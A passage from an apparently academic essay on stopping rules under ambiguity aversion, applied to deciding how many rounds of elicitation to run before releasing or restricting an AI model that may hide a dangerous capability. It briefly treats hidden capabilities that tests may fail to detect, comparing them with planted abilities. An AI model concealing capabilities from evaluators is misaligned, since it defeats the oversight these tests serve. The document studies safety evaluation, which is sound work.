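When the condition does matter, one response is to enlarge the set until it includes all the pasted distributions, as Epstein and Ji (2017) do in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*. They doubt that anyone should recommend a rule that produces inconsistent plans and then advise people to plan around their own later changes of mind. Another response is to keep the original set and study how a person who foresees the inconsistency would behave, as Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) do in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*.

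The third response changes the updating rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built software agents that choose by worst cases but, after an observation, still count the value of the branches that didn't happen. This rule removes the mistake in Riedel's game. After an up step, the player adds what the down branch would have contributed under each possibility. Waiting then totals 8/3 under both possibilities, while stopping totals 7/3 under one and 10/3 under the other. Waiting has the better worst total, so the player waits, as originally planned. The drawback is that events that never occurred affect what the player does now, and Elga objected to something similar in the case of Sally. Aryal and colleagues tried their agents only on simple decision problems without changing states,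 so the rule is untested for deciding when to stop.

For elicitation, the choice between the original set and the enlarged one should depend on whether the team's methods change between rounds. If the team runs the same battery of prompts each week, the enlarged set contains beliefs that make no sense, such as that the battery was powerful last week and is useless this week. If the team changes its methods from week to week, power can vary, and a set that lets it vary is more accurate than one that fixes d. Riedel's exact condition requires more than letting power vary, because pasting doesn't account for the fact that the model's true state stays the same between rounds.

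### How caution can bring stopping forward

Cautious people often test for longer, but both papers on learning describe circumstances in which aversion to ambiguity makes people stop sooner.

Epstein and Ji add learning to Ellsberg's urns. One urn is half red and half blue. In the other, the share of red is somewhat above or below one half, and a person can pay to watch a noisy signal of which it is before choosing a bet. With one set of values for the cost and the noise, the person pays to learn if the probability that the urn leans red is known only to lie between 0.48 and 0.52. If the range is 0.475 to 0.525, the person doesn't pay to learn and bets on the known urn. More ambiguity means longer learning until the range is so wide that the person doesn't learn at all.

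This happens because a cautious person is also pessimistic about the signal. Whichever way the evidence has started to point, in the worst case the truth lies the other way and the next observations will make the evidence less clear. Learning then looks slow, and if it looks slow enough, it isn't worth starting. The maximum number of rounds rose and fell in the same way when only a find allowed restriction, although there the pessimism was directly about d.

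Epstein and Ji also consider a person choosing between two statistical hypotheses. They prove that if everyone with a single prior from the set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the cautious person should stop too. But if all of them would continue, the cautious person may still do better to stop, because the enlarged set contains pasted beliefs that none of them hold, under which the signal is less informative. By contrast, E-admissibility on the original set requires continuing whenever that is the best option under every member. Maximality on that set requires it if one continuing plan beats each way of stopping under every member, as happens before each of the first three rounds of the running example with d at 0.5.

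Auster and colleagues use a model that is closer to elicitation. A person pays for every moment spent searching for a breakthrough that can happen in only one of two states. Their example is the head of a biotech company looking for proof that a drug works. Someone with a single prior searches until a long run of failures makes success unlikely, then gives up.

With a set of priors, the worst case changes during the search. At first, the main worry is that the drug doesn't work and the search is futile, so the relevant prior is the one that gives success the lowest probability. Near the originally planned stopping point, the main worry is abandoning a drug that works, so the relevant prior is the one that gives success the highest probability. The person now wants to continue well past that point.

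A person who foresees this has a reason to quit before it happens. Auster and colleagues find that the person goes through a middle stage of stopping at random, with a small chance at each moment, if the range of priors is wide enough and searching is neither too expensive nor too unattractive compared with the alternatives. Randomising protects against both errors because it makes the expected payoff the same in both states. Some people therefore stop hastily in the middle stage, while those who get through it search for a long time. A wider range of priors strengthens both effects.

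This reversal can't occur in the release decision as set up here, because it requires each state to make one action's outcome better and the other's worse. D makes release and testing worse and leaves the loss from restriction at 40, so it improves neither. Auster and colleagues note that in such cases a cautious person acts like someone with a single prior at the pessimistic end, which is what happened with d at 0.5. The reversal could occur if restricting a dangerous model caused a smaller loss than restricting a harmless one, perhaps because users would miss out on less that they ought to have had, and if the range of p reached high enough for that difference to matter. An evaluator in that position could plan to stop after ten rounds and end up running twenty, and might reasonably ask someone else to hold the team to ten.

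### General conditions

The results for release don't depend on the particular losses. Let H be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, R the loss from restricting and c the cost of a round. Let r be a member's probability that the next round finds the capability, which is pd when the member has a single value of d. Release is best for that member exactly when

p ≤ R/H and r ≤ c/(H − R).

E-admissibility permits release if at least one member meets both conditions. Both criteria require release if every member meets both, leaving ties aside.

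The criteria require another round if every member of the credal set has r above c/(H − R) and some testing plan has an expected loss below R under all of them. At the start of the running example, both conditions hold if d is at least about 0.105. The criteria require restriction if immediate release and every testing plan have expected losses above R under every member. That can't happen while p may be as low as 0.01, because the expected loss from immediate release at that value is only 10.

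What the criteria permit or require therefore depends on the lowest defensible d. If it is above about 0.105, the evaluator must begin by testing. If it is between 0.078 and 0.104, release is permitted at once but restriction isn't. If it is between about 0.026 and 0.078, all three options are permitted at first, but enough null results will eventually require release. If it is below about 0.026, testing stops being permitted at the 38th null result, when the highest p in the set is still above 0.04, and the evaluator must then choose between release and restriction.

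These thresholds assume that power stays the same in every round, which the evidence from planted abilities can't establish. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a hidden capability has a probability w of behaving like a planted one, and that rounds are useless otherwise. The first round may have a respectable average power, but null results eventually stop lowering p, as they did for the Bayesian who thought that d might be 0. Starting from p = 0.10, even an unlimited number of null results would lower p to 0.04 only if w were at least 0.625. Applying the average power from planted cases to 33 rounds in a row would therefore badly overstate the evidence from those rounds.

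### How much depends on the losses

The loss of 1,000 from releasing a dangerous model is the least certain number in the example. The next table varies this loss, keeping restriction at 40 and a round at 1, and shows how many null results it takes before release is required.

| Loss from releasing a dangerous model | d = 0.5 | d from 0.05 to 0.5 | d from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
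| 1,000 | 6 | 33 | Never |
| 10,000 | 10 | 79 | Never |

If the power d is known to be 0.5, the size of the loss has little effect on when to stop. Each null result halves the odds of D, so a fiftyfold increase in the loss adds only six rounds. If d may be 0.05, the same increase adds 73 rounds. An evaluator with a weak test therefore needs a more precise estimate of how bad the outcome would be than one with a good test.

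The right-hand column shows a qualitative change when the loss passes 400. At a loss of 200, even the member who has p = 0.10 and believes the tests are useless prefers release, with an expected loss of 20, to restriction, with a loss of 40. Only the members who still see some value in testing then need to be persuaded by null results. Above 400, the member who believes the tests are useless prefers restriction, and no amount of testing can change that.

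Release without testing is no longer permitted when the loss is high enough. If the loss is 10,000, release has an expected loss of at least 100 before any testing, and neither criterion permits it at the outset in any of the three cases. When d may be zero, the two main results, that release is permitted at once and that it is never required, hold together only if the loss is between 400 and 4,000, or 10 to 100 times the cost of restriction. In that interval, the break-even probability R/H lies inside the range of p. Outside it, the same choice is best under every member of the credal set, at least if testing is useless.

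Gamma-maximin is just as sensitive to the size of the loss. When d could be 0.05 or lower, it requires immediate release if the loss is 200 and immediate restriction if the loss is 1,000. Riedel assumes that payoffs are bounded. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model had no upper limit, release and every testing plan that might miss the capability could all have infinite expected losses, and they could not then be ranked by expected loss.
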